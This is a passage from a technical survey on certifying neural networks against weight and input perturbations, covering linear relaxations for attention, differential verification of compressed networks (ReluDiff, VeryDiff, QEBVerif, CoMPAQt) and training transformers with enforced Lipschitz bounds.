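The product exceeds the lower plane by (x − l_x)(y − l_y), and the upper plane exceeds the product by (x − l_x)(u_y − y). Neither gap can be negative inside the ranges, so both bounds are sound. At its worst corner, each plane differs from the product by w_x w_y, where w_x and w_y are the widths of the ranges.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add the mirror-image planes, which are exact on the opposite edges:

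xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y and xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

The lower bound at each point is the higher of the two lower planes. Let s and t be the positions of x and y within their ranges, scaled from 0 to 1. The gaps between xy and the two planes are then st and (1 − s)(1 − t), in units of w_x w_y. Their product is s(1 − s) × t(1 − t), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller gap is at most 1/4. Both gaps equal 1/4 at the centre of the ranges, so the largest gap for the combined bound is w_x w_y/4. The same argument works for the upper planes.

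Keeping both planes for every product is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially as the verifier substitutes back through the layers. Verifiers instead use one plane for the lower bound and one for the upper bound, and each can be a weighted average of the two planes on its side. Equal weights give the smallest worst-case error over the whole range, w_x w_y/2.

In the small network, the planes of Shi and colleagues give

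margin ≥ 1.8w₂ − 2.2w₃ + 0.5h − 0.58.

The two terms in h partly cancel. The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 0.02 at w₂ = 1.3, w₃ = 1.2 and h = 1.8, which is just enough to certify the prediction. Using the mirror-image upper plane for w₃h gives the exact answer.

| Method | Lowest margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.30 |
| Planes of Shi and colleagues | 0.02 |
| Same lower plane, mirror-image upper plane | 0.18 |
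| True worst case | 0.18 |

A query-key score sums d_K products and divides by √d_K. If every query and key entry has a range of width w and both planes are used, the gap on each side of the score is at most √d_K w²/4. For d_K = 128, this bound is about 2.8w², or 0.03 for w = 0.1 and 2.8 for w = 1.

### From scores to the attention output

Liu and colleagues explain that the method of Shi and colleagues splits softmax into simpler steps. It bounds the exponential of each score with straight lines, sums the exponentials, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and uses the product planes again to bound the product of each exponential and the reciprocal. It then uses another set of planes to bound the multiplication by the value vectors.

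Each step adds slack. The upper line for the exponential joins its values at the two ends of the score's range. At the centre of that range, the line is 1.54 times as high as the exponential if the score can move by 1 in either direction, and 10 times as high if it can move by 3.

Interval propagation also gives loose bounds because it does not use the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, each of which can move by 1, and both have a value of 5. The output is always 5, but each attention weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88, so intervals give an output between 1.2 and 8.8. With 1,000 such tokens, the upper limit rises to about 37. A verifier can remove this part of the slack by intersecting the computed range with the convex hull of the value vectors.

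Uncertain values loosen even a linear relaxation. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the attention weights' ranges have a total width of about 7.2. If each value has a range of width w, the gap for the weighted sum can reach 7.2 × w/4 = 1.8w even when the relaxation uses both planes, even though uncertainty in the values moves the true output, a weighted average of them, by at most w/2.

The attention outputs then feed into the next layer's queries and keys. The gap for a score is proportional to the product of two widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the gap. A relaxation can therefore be accurate for small perturbations but lose nearly all its precision over a few layers once the ranges pass a certain width.

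### Certifying a set of weight changes

If only one layer's weights are uncertain and the input is known, that layer receives exact activations, so its outputs are linear in the uncertain weights. Only the later nonlinear functions need relaxing. Weng and colleagues use this to derive a closed formula for the lowest possible margin when every weight in one layer can move by up to ε. They then search for the largest ε that keeps the margin positive.

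The method was tested on fully connected image classifiers with 10 layers. The table gives the certified radius for each of the last four layers, with the other layers unchanged. It also gives the largest weight change made by an attack that alters a single layer to cause chosen misclassifications.

| Layer | Certified, MNIST | Attack, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
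| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

Each step away from the output reduces the certified radius by a factor of 11 to 39. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding to the nearest value needs about 7 bits to stay within the MNIST radius for layer 10, and about 19 bits for layer 7. The attack sizes fall by only a factor of two to four over the same layers. This suggests that much of the decline in the certified radius is slack in the bound, though the attack does not necessarily find the smallest harmful change.

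When several layers change at once, Weng and colleagues use intervals instead. They also use the single-layer radii to limit how far rounding can move each layer's weights during quantization. This raised the test accuracy of a quantized eight-layer network by around 10%, but it does not certify the quantized network, because each radius assumes that no other layer changes. The limit was also usually the median radius over 100 training images, so about half of those images had a smaller radius.

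Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, cover changes to all layers with a closed formula. It is a version of the layer-swapping sum that measures errors by their largest entry. An error of up to ε per weight in layer k changes the margin between classes i and j by at most

ε × ‖zₖ₋₁‖₁ × (largest absolute row sums of the layers between k and the output) × ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖₁.

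Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the two classes' rows in the output matrix. The vector zₖ₋₁ contains the largest activations that any permitted weights can produce. To compute it, one raises every weight by ε, except in the first layer, where each weight moves by ε in the direction of its input's sign. The output layer adds 2ε times the sum of its largest possible inputs. For the small network, the two terms are 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.88, so the formula certifies a margin of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, the same margin that the planes of Shi and colleagues certify.

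Adding this bound to the training loss, together with a penalty on matrix norms, made a four-layer MNIST classifier more robust. Tsai and colleagues measured this with a 200-step attack that searches for harmful weight changes. The area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size roughly doubled. With 2-bit weights, accuracy fell a third as much as in a standard network. These results are empirical, since a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists.

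Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automate linear relaxation for general networks. Their software, auto_LiRPA, represents a model as a graph of operations whose inputs include both the data and the weights. Any input can be uncertain, and the product planes handle multiplications in which both factors are uncertain. To test uncertain weights, the researchers trained a classifier with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons to minimise an upper bound on the loss over all weight changes up to a given Euclidean length. Test accuracy tended to improve, especially with very large training batches, although they note that side effects of the new objective could explain this.

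The most extensive tests with uncertain weights concern hardware attacks that flip bits in a network's memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks networks that already have 4-bit or 8-bit weights. It replaces one weight with a range that contains every value the attacker could produce, then computes bounds on the outputs. To tighten the bounds, it relaxes the weight and the preceding ReLU as a single operation, treats positive and negative values separately, and splits ranges that are too wide. It passes any cases that remain unresolved to an exact solver.

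On MNIST classifiers with 4-bit weights and up to four flipped bits, the range analysis proved about 98% of the sampled parameters safe for a fixed image. It proved 95% safe when the image could also vary within the largest radius tested. The largest networks had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 6 million parameters.

Certifying a whole network is harder because a single unsafe parameter lets the attack succeed. In one 8-bit network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, 99.9% of the parameters were safe, but BFAVerifier found a successful single-bit attack for all 20 test images. For larger networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, it proved 316 of 360 cases safe, found attacks in 10, and reached the one-hour time limit in the other 34. These tests alter one parameter at a time, whereas compression changes almost every weight.

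### Transformers with uncertain inputs

Verifiers for transformers usually keep the weights fixed and check whether changes to the input can alter a classification. Xu and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and allowed synonyms to replace some of the words. With ordinary training, the model classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. When one word could change, intervals proved that the classification would stay correct for only 0.6% of sentences, compared with 65.0% for their best linear relaxation. When six words could change, linear relaxation proved this for 38.7%.

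Including the bounds in the training loss nearly removed the difference between the methods. After training for six changes, intervals verified 76.6% of sentences and linear relaxation verified 77.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell to about 78.5%.

DeepT, by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, uses zonotopes. A zonotope writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, each between −1 and 1. In the small network, h = 2 + 0.2e₁ and w₂ = 1.5 + 0.2e₂, so

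w₂h = 3 + 0.3e₁ + 0.4e₂ + 0.04e₁e₂.

The last term is not linear, so the verifier replaces e₁e₂ with a new noise variable, e₃. Its coefficient of 0.04 is again the product of the two widths divided by four. The other logit also contains e₁, so the shared part cancels in the margin, and the lower limit is again 0.02. DeepT extends zonotopes with noise variables whose combined length is limited, which suits perturbations measured by Euclidean length or by the sum of absolute changes.

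*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that its verifier, DeepT, achieves average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. DeepT also certified long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Liu and colleagues improve the planes instead. One version of their tool, BuFFeT, picks a plane for each product by a simple rule. A slower version uses gradient descent to find the weighted averages that give the highest provable margin. They tested both on classifiers with up to six layers of width 512, and on TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. They let the embedding of one word move by a limited total amount, and searched for the largest amount the tool could certify.

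The new planes made little difference for one-layer models. For six-layer models, BuFFeT's certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the rule, and up to 3.6 times as large with gradient descent, as with the planes of Shi and colleagues. The improvement probably grows with depth because tighter ranges in one layer also reduce the gaps in the next.

Liu and colleagues' standard classifiers are also easier to bound than full-size language models because their normalisation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes it linear. In a full-size model with RMSNorm, the normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, so a verifier would have to relax a square, a root, a reciprocal and a product in every sub-block.

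### Uncertain weights and attention together

No published test of these verifiers combines uncertain weights with attention. The software of Xu and colleagues contains the necessary parts, but they tested uncertain weights only on the small three-layer classifier, and in the transformer they varied only the words. Soltanalian's error budget covers both, using norms instead of computed ranges.

A rough estimate for a full-size model can use the earlier attention head, with d = 4096, d_K = 128 and a rounding step of 0.01, which is about the step of a 4-bit grid for such a matrix. The first layer receives a known text, so only the weights are uncertain. The absolute values of the entries in a normalised vector typically add up to about 3,270. If each weight can move by 0.005, each query and key entry can move by about 16, although a typical entry has a size of only 1. A single attention score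 can then change by more than 3,000.

Interval arithmetic adds no slack to this number. Each query or key weight enters a given score only once, so some pair of matrices in the box changes the score by that much, and no relaxation can give a smaller valid bound. Limiting the change to about 1 would require a rounding step some 300 times smaller, which takes about eight more bits per weight. By contrast, the earlier estimate of a typical score change, which assumed independent rounding errors, was 0.26.

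### Precision and computing cost

Interval bounds take little enough computation to use on large models. A layer in the form used by Weng and colleagues mainly needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, where an ordinary run needs one. The obstacle is how quickly the ranges widen, so more computing power would not help much.

Linear relaxation takes much more computation than interval analysis. For a plain network with L layers of N neurons, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* reports that interval analysis takes computation proportional to LN². For DeepPoly, a standard linear relaxation, the computation grows like L²N³ because the verifier has to substitute back through the network for every neuron. Ignoring constants, DeepPoly therefore takes LN times as much computation, which is about 3,000 times as much for six layers of width 512 and about 260,000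 times as much for 64 layers of width 4,096. A strictly sound implementation must also allow for rounding in its own arithmetic.

The table shows how computing time grows in practice. It gives the average time Liu and colleagues took to find one certified radius for the film-review classifiers on two graphics processors.

| Layers | Planes of Shi and colleagues | Planes chosen by rule | Planes chosen by gradient descent |
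|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |

The six-layer model has roughly 9 million weights in its layers, several hundred times fewer than a model with seven billion. At this depth, gradient descent takes about 85 times as long as using fixed planes and increases the certified radius by a factor of at most 3.6. An exact solver removes the relaxation's slack, but Zhang and colleagues ran into time limits on a model with about 110,000 parameters, even with only one of them altered.

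Extra computation can tighten a relaxation, but it cannot change the worst case over the set of weights the relaxation covers. For a finished checkpoint, the weight change is a single known matrix, so that set can be much smaller, and a verifier can directly track the difference between the original and compressed networks.

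## Computed bounds on the difference between two networks

For a single prompt, we can run the original and compressed models and compare their logits. A guarantee over a set of inputs, such as every small change to an image, needs a proof because the set usually contains too many inputs to test. An ordinary verifier can bound each network's outputs over the set, and subtracting one range from the other gives a sound but very loose bound on the output change. Differential verification avoids much of this looseness by bounding the difference between the two networks directly, layer by layer.

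### Two identical networks

If two copies of the one-weight network f(x) = 2x receive the same input x, the difference between their outputs is always 0. When x lies between −1 and 1, each output lies between −2 and 2, and subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −4 and 4. This range is too wide because it is computed without requiring x to be the same in both copies, so it includes cases such as x = 1 in one copy and x = −1 in the other.

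*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses an example in which compression rounds a weight of 2.1 to 2. The output changes by −0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. Subtracting the two output ranges gives −4.1 to 4.1, which is 41 times as wide as the true range. Finer rounding barely narrows the computed range. With an original weight of 2.01, the output changes by at most 0.01, but the computed range is still −4.01 to 4.01.

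One remedy is to merge the two networks into one that takes x once and outputs the difference. A linear relaxation of the merged network combines 2x and −2.1x into −0.1x, which is exact, but this stops working once the networks contain a ReLU whose input can have either sign. For two identical copies of ReLU(2x), the relaxation places each copy below the line x + 1 and above a line 2αx, with α between 0 and 1. To bound the difference, it uses the upper line for one copy and the lower line for the other. With the best choice, α = 1/2, these lines are 1 apart everywhere, so the computed difference runs from −1 to 1 even though the true difference is 0.

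Paulsen and colleagues tried this on existing verifiers by merging a network with itself. DeepPoly, which uses linear relaxation, could not prove that the two copies agree, however long it ran. ReluVal, which repeatedly splits the input range, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff, their differential verifier, proved in less than a second that the outputs agree to within any chosen tolerance.

### Carrying the difference through a layer

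Let x be a layer's input in the original network, x̂ its input in the compressed network, and δ = x̂ − x. For a linear layer, the outputs differ by

Ŵx̂ − Wx = Ŵδ + ΔW x.

This is the recurrence for a linear stack with the roles of the two models exchanged. ReluDiff evaluates it with ranges instead of norms. This requires a range for x as well as for δ, so ReluDiff also runs an ordinary interval analysis. For identical networks, δ and ΔW are both zero, so the computed difference stays zero.

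A ReLU preserves the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. If a neuron's input is a in the original network and â in the compressed one, ReLU(â) − ReLU(a) therefore lies between 0 and â − a. For example, if â − a is known to lie between −0.3 and −0.1, the difference after the ReLU lies between −0.3 and 0. If the neuron is active in both networks on every input in the set, the difference is unchanged, and if it is always inactive in both, the difference becomes 0. In other cases, the ranges of a and â can tighten the limits.

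With a ReLU after the single weight, this rule gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference. The true range is −0.1 to 0, and subtracting the two networks' separate ranges gives −2.1 to 2. The published version of ReluDiff gives −0.1 to 2 because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter upper limit when they submitted the paper.

They also work through an example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, whose weights they round to whole numbers. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other bounds the output change between −25.76 and 22.93. ReluDiff bounds it between −0.53 and 6.81, a range less than a sixth as wide.

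If the final range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits one input's range in half and analyses each half separately. It chooses the input with the largest product of range width and an upper limit on how much the two networks' gradients differ for that input. On one group of 42 aircraft collision-avoidance problems, ReluDiff checked about 66,000 pieces of the input range, while ReluVal checked more than 66 million. Splitting works well for these networks because they have only five inputs. A transformer receives thousands of numbers for each token, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of splits.

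### From ReluDiff to differential zonotopes

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition. They truncated the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, which changes all but the smallest weights by at most about 0.1%. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties. The other verifiers, which were given each pair merged into one network, proved at most 413.

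On the largest network, which had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels. The tolerance was also generous, allowing the score of the chosen digit to change by 1, where scores typically lie between −10 and 10.

The same group's next tool, NeuroDiff, used tighter approximations. VeryDiff, which Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, introduced, replaces the symbolic intervals of both earlier tools with zonotopes. It computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, and all three share noise variables. In the one-weight example, the difference before the ReLU is −0.1x. After the ReLU, VeryDiff's rule gives

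−0.05x + 0.05e,

where e is a new noise variable between −1 and 1. The range is still −0.1 to 0.1, but half of the difference is now an explicit multiple of x, so later layers can cancel it against other terms in x.

The tests used pruned networks, some of which had been trained further. VeryDiff proved that the output change stayed within the tolerance in 457 digit recognition cases and 169 collision avoidance cases, compared with 410 and 121 for NeuroDiff.

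Teuber and colleagues also compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On a separate set of digit problems, VeryDiff proved 352 and α,β-CROWN proved 175, but α,β-CROWN found more inputs that broke the tolerance, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. On the collision avoidance problems, VeryDiff proved 150 and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

Most of VeryDiff's advantage on digits came from tracking the difference between the two networks, which let it prove about 15 times as many problems as it did without tracking. Teuber and colleagues warn that this advantage may shrink as the weight changes grow and errors from the ReLU approximations accumulate. Rounding weights to 4 bits changes them far more than the 16-bit truncation in the ReluDiff tests.

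### Why the top class is harder to protect

Teuber and colleagues found that a tighter bound on the output change did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class, and that tracking the difference between the networks made these proofs slower.

The half-margin rule helps explain the result. Suppose a verifier proves that compression changes the margin between two classes by at most 0.1 anywhere in the input set. On an input where the original margin is 0.05, this bound cannot rule out a change of class. A tighter bound leaves fewer such inputs but does not eliminate them, so a proof that the class never changes must rely on information about the compressed network's own outputs to cover them. Teuber and colleagues argue that every form of differential verification has this limitation, whatever shapes it uses to enclose the values.

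Their solution is to require agreement only where the original network is confident. If it gives its top class a probability of at least p, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 this is about 2.2. Proving that no logit moves by as much as 1.1 therefore guarantees that the top class stays the same on every input where the original model is at least 90% confident. However, the guarantee excludes the inputs on which compression is most likely to change the top class. In Wu and Xu's experiment, for example, a 90% threshold would have excluded all 22 prompts on which the top token changed.

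Teuber and colleagues tested this property on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. At a confidence threshold of 99%, tracking the difference made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster. The threshold matters because some proofs succeeded only for inputs with a confidence of at least 99.99999%.

### Bounds by optimisation

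Another approach treats the largest output change as an optimisation problem. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, replace each activation function with quadratic constraints that it always satisfies. For a ReLU with input a and output y, for example, y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) = 0. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle reliably, then searches for a combination of these constraints that proves a bound of the form

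‖f̂(x̂) − f(x)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x‖² + γ₂‖x̂‖² + γ₃‖x − x̂‖²,

with the constants as small as possible. Here f is the original network and f̂ is the quantized or pruned one. The two inputs can differ because the method also covers rounding of the input. The bound holds for every input in a chosen set, and the constraints can link neurons in one network to neurons in the other.

The main obstacle is the time and memory the computation needs. For related programs that certify a single network, Li and colleagues cite a running time that grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and memory that grows with the fourth. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) reports that the method scales only to tiny networks, such as one with four hidden layers of ten neurons each. At the sixth-power rate, a single layer of 4,096 neurons would take about 10¹² times as long as that 40-neuron network.

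### QEBVerif's two stages

Zhang, Song and Sun's tool QEBVerif handles much larger networks and accounts for rounding in both activations and weights. Its first stage is a differential analysis like ReluDiff's. Rounding an activation adds an error of up to half a step at each hidden neuron. The quantized neuron also has a maximum output, so the analysis must distinguish 18 cases for each pair of neurons instead of ReluDiff's nine.

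If the first stage cannot prove that the two networks' outputs always differ by less than the tolerance, the second stage encodes both networks exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). Given enough time, a solver either proves this or finds an input that violates the tolerance.

The table gives first-stage results for digit classifiers with between 100 and 4,096 hidden neurons, when every pixel could change by up to 3 levels. Each width is the size of the computed range for the change in the predicted digit's score, averaged over the tasks. "Proved" is the number of tasks, out of 150, that the first stage proved by tracking the difference, with tolerances from 1 to 8.

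| Hidden layers | 4 bits: width from subtracting ranges | 4 bits: width from tracking the difference | 4 bits: proved | 8 bits: width from subtracting ranges | 8 bits: width from tracking the difference | 8 bits: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 88 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 49 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 47.8 | 14.9 | 1 | 55.4 | 3.5 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 22.7 | 11.1 | 35 | 32.4 | 2.4 | 128 |
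| 4 × 1,024 | 140 | 50.3 | 1 | 226 | 6.2 | 27 |

Tracking the difference gives a narrower range in every row, and the improvement is much larger at 8 bits than at 4. But the range still widens with depth, slightly more than doubling with each extra layer in the 4-bit networks with 100 neurons per layer. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but if the width doubled at every layer, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ over 63 more layers. Such growth is likely, because the linear rule widens the range of δ just as ordinary interval analysis widens the ranges of the activations.

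At low precision, tracking the difference can give a wider range than subtracting the two networks' separate ranges. For a 4-bit collision-avoidance network and the smallest set of inputs, QEBVerif's more precise variant gave a range 145.7 wide, while subtraction gave 0.70. At 10 bits, the variant gave 0.01 and subtraction gave 3.67. With 4-bit activations, each layer adds large rounding errors, which later layers magnify. The ranges computed separately for the quantized network can't grow this way because its activations can't leave the 4-bit range. Compression that rounds only the weights avoids this source of error.

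Zhang and colleagues ran both stages on 2,700 tasks with a time limit of one hour each, and left out the largest network to save time. The first stage alone proved 60% of the tasks, and the full method settled 89%. Passing the first stage's difference ranges to the solver as extra constraints accounted for 79 of the settled tasks.

### A margin to check at run time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) present CoMPAQt in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*. CoMPAQt computes a margin rather than a limit on the output change. For each class, it bounds the largest margin the quantized network can have on any input where the quantized network chooses that class and the original chooses another. If the quantized network's margin on a new input is above the bound for the class it chooses, the original network would choose the same class. Users can check this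 without running the original.

The bound covers every input with entries between 0 and 1, not just small changes to known examples. CoMPAQt also uses a mixed-integer program, but encoding an 8-bit ReLU exactly would require up to 256 steps, so it encloses the steps in a parallelogram that extends half a step above and below the ordinary ReLU. It also computes limits on the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons and adds them as constraints, which reduces the number of cases to search.

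Because the guarantee is so broad, the networks are small, with either two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. The next table covers a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The middle columns give the average bound over the ten digits and the share of test images whose margin exceeds the bound for their predicted digit. The last column gives the share of test images on which the two networks agreed.

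| Bits | Margin bound | Images with a guarantee | Images with the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.85 | 14.0% | 98.66% |
| 12 | 0.16 | 91.0% | 99.91% |
| 16 | 0.012 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits, the guarantee covers about one in seven images, although the networks agree on nearly all of them. Using a single threshold per class makes some of this gap unavoidable, because one input with a large margin whose class changes raises the bound for all the others. The relaxations and time limits also loosen the bound. Across all the networks with standard rounding, including those for two tabular datasets, the guarantee covers 54.7% of test inputs at 8 bits, 90.4% at 12 bits and 99.2% at 16 bits.

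Inputs whose margin is below the bound can still get a guarantee. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen send them to a 12-bit network, then to a 16-bit one, and finally to the original if necessary. The result always matches the original's class, and the multiplications take 3.8 times less computation on average than running the original every time. If someone could compute the bound for a language model, greedy decoding could use the same scheme, running the original model only at tokens where the compressed model's margin is small.

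### What attention would need

ReluDiff, VeryDiff, QEBVerif and CoMPAQt verify feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Zhang and colleagues also cite DiffRNN, which extends differential verification to recurrent networks. Attention needs further rules because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all four can differ between the two models.

Consider one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key, which become q + δq and k + δk after compression. Their product changes by

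δq (k + δk) + q δk.

Both terms contain a difference, so the result is zero for identical models, and the relaxation error is proportional to the size of the differences. Suppose the query and key entries have ranges of width 1 in both models, and δq and δk have ranges of width 0.01. If the verifier keeps both product planes on each side, the two terms together have a gap of at most 2 × 0.01/4 = 0.005. Relaxing the product separately in each model leaves a gap of up to 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, however similar the models are.

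Softmax then turns the score changes into changes in the attention weights. If token j's score changes by cⱼ, its weight changes from pⱼ to

p̂ⱼ = pⱼ e^(cⱼ) / Σᵢ pᵢ e^(cᵢ).

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights, so a good rule would track how the scores change relative to each other. As before, if no score changes by more than c, the attention weights change by at most c in total.

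The values differ too. If token j's value changes from vⱼ to vⱼ + δvⱼ, the attention output changes by

Σⱼ p̂ⱼ δvⱼ + Σⱼ (p̂ⱼ − pⱼ) vⱼ.

The first sum is again no larger than the largest value change. In the second sum, the weight changes add up to zero, so we can subtract the same number from every vⱼ without changing the sum. Suppose the values lie between 4 and 6, none of them changes by more than 0.01, and no score changes by more than 0.1. Subtracting 5 from each value leaves numbers of size at most 1, so the output changes by at most 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11. If we instead computed each network's output range separately and subtracted the ranges, the bound would be 2.01.

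Soltanalian's error budget splits the attention error in a similar way but does not subtract a common value. A full differential verifier for transformers would also need rules for RMSNorm, which divides by a quantity that differs between the models, and for the products in SwiGLU. Merging the two transformers into one network would avoid the need for new rules, since the software of Xu and colleagues accepts general graphs of operations. However, the software would relax each copy separately, which would bring back the kind of gap that appeared between two identical ReLUs.

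The new rules would help most while the score changes stay small. Once scores can change by several units, only the convex-hull cap described earlier still limits the output change. In the first layer, a token's vector does not depend on its neighbours, so if the input set allows certain words to be replaced by synonyms, a verifier could compute the exact score change for every permitted pair of tokens. From the second layer on, each vector depends on the whole text so far, so the verifier would have to return to ranges that can widen at every layer.

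## Experiments that train transformers to a chosen Lipschitz bound

Developers can also design and train a transformer so that its computed Lipschitz bound stays below a number they choose in advance. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* for language models with up to 145 million parameters. On web text, they could achieve either a small bound or competitive performance, but not both.

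### Design changes that keep the bound finite

Newhouse and colleagues measure the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the size of a text by the largest RMS among its token vectors. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's RMS. For a square matrix, this equals the ordinary operator norm. All norms and Lipschitz constants below use these definitions of size.

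Two of the design changes come from Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*. One replaces each residual addition with a weighted average. In a model with N residual connections, the update becomes

v ← (1 − 1/N) v + (1/N) F(v).

If the branch F has Lipschitz constant K, one connection magnifies differences by at most 1 + (K − 1)/N, and all N together magnify them by at most e^(K−1). When K = 1, the bound for all N is 1 at any depth, compared with 2ᴺ for ordinary residual connections.

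The other change is to divide attention scores by the query width d_K instead of its square root. If no query or key has an RMS above 1, every score then lies between −1 and 1. Large and colleagues prove that attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the values also have an RMS of at most 1 and the input change is measured by adding the sizes of the changes in queries, keys and values. They also multiply the attention output by 1/3, because a change in the tokens affects all three.

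Large and colleagues keep layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences when a token's entries are nearly equal. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a vision transformer, replaces it with an operation that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model also multiplies each residual branch by a small learned weight α. If α is one over the number of branches, the model's Lipschitz constant is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch. However, *LipsFormer* imposes these limits only at the start of training, so the weights and α can grow afterwards.

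Newhouse and colleagues remove normalisation and cap the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also limit the RMS of each token's embedding to 1 and divide the activation function GELU by 1.1289, its maximum slope.

These limits restrict what the model can compute. When attention scores lie between −1 and 1, one token's attention weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's, so in a text of 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.7% of a head's attention. A higher cap on the query and key matrices lets a head focus on fewer tokens but raises the Lipschitz bound.

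### From input changes to weight changes

All these bounds concern changes to the input, but they also limit the effect of weight changes. As in the layer-swapping sum, an error from one layer's weights reaches the output through the later layers, so its effect on the output depends on how sensitive those layers are to their inputs.

Large and colleagues use this relation to define the modular norm, a single measure of the size of a change to all the weights. They use it to limit how far each layer moves in a training step, so that one learning rate works for models of different widths and depths. Their guarantee requires the weight matrices to have norms of at most 1. They meet this condition at the start of training but do not enforce it afterward.

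Their inequalities apply to infinitesimal weight changes, but they extend to rounding if the original and compressed matrices both have norms of at most 1. Every matrix on the straight line between them then also has a norm of at most 1, so adding up the small changes along that line bounds the total change.

### Keeping weights under a cap

The choice of optimizer affects how easily training can enforce a cap. With Muon, an optimizer that gives its updates a controlled operator norm, no step changes a matrix by more than the learning rate η. Weight decay with strength λ also shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at each step. A matrix of norm w therefore has a norm of at most

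w(1 − λη) + η

after the step, which is smaller than w whenever w exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 stays below 10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this argument to bound the product of a network's layer norms throughout training. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no comparable limit on its updates.

Newhouse and colleagues also test methods that act directly on the singular values. If a matrix has singular values 20, 3 and 1 and the cap is 10, spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix, giving 10, 1.5 and 0.5. Spectral capping reduces only the value above the cap, giving 10, 3 and 1. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so their "soft cap" and "hard cap" methods approximate the cap with different polynomials of the matrix.

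Across 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave both lower losses and smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers both had about 45% accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and a soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The classifier with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under deliberate changes to the images.

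### Computing the bound

The algorithm first bounds the size of the activations. Let B be a limit on the RMS of any token entering a sub-block, starting at 1 for the embeddings. Averaging over tokens cannot increase the largest RMS, so attention's output has RMS at most ‖W_V‖ ‖W_O‖ B before it is multiplied by 1/3. GELU never increases the size of a number, so the feed-forward layer's output has RMS at most ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ B/1.1289. The residual average then gives the limit for the next sub-block.

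The next stage bounds the Lipschitz constants. If ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are limits on the RMS of the queries, keys and values, attention's constant is at most

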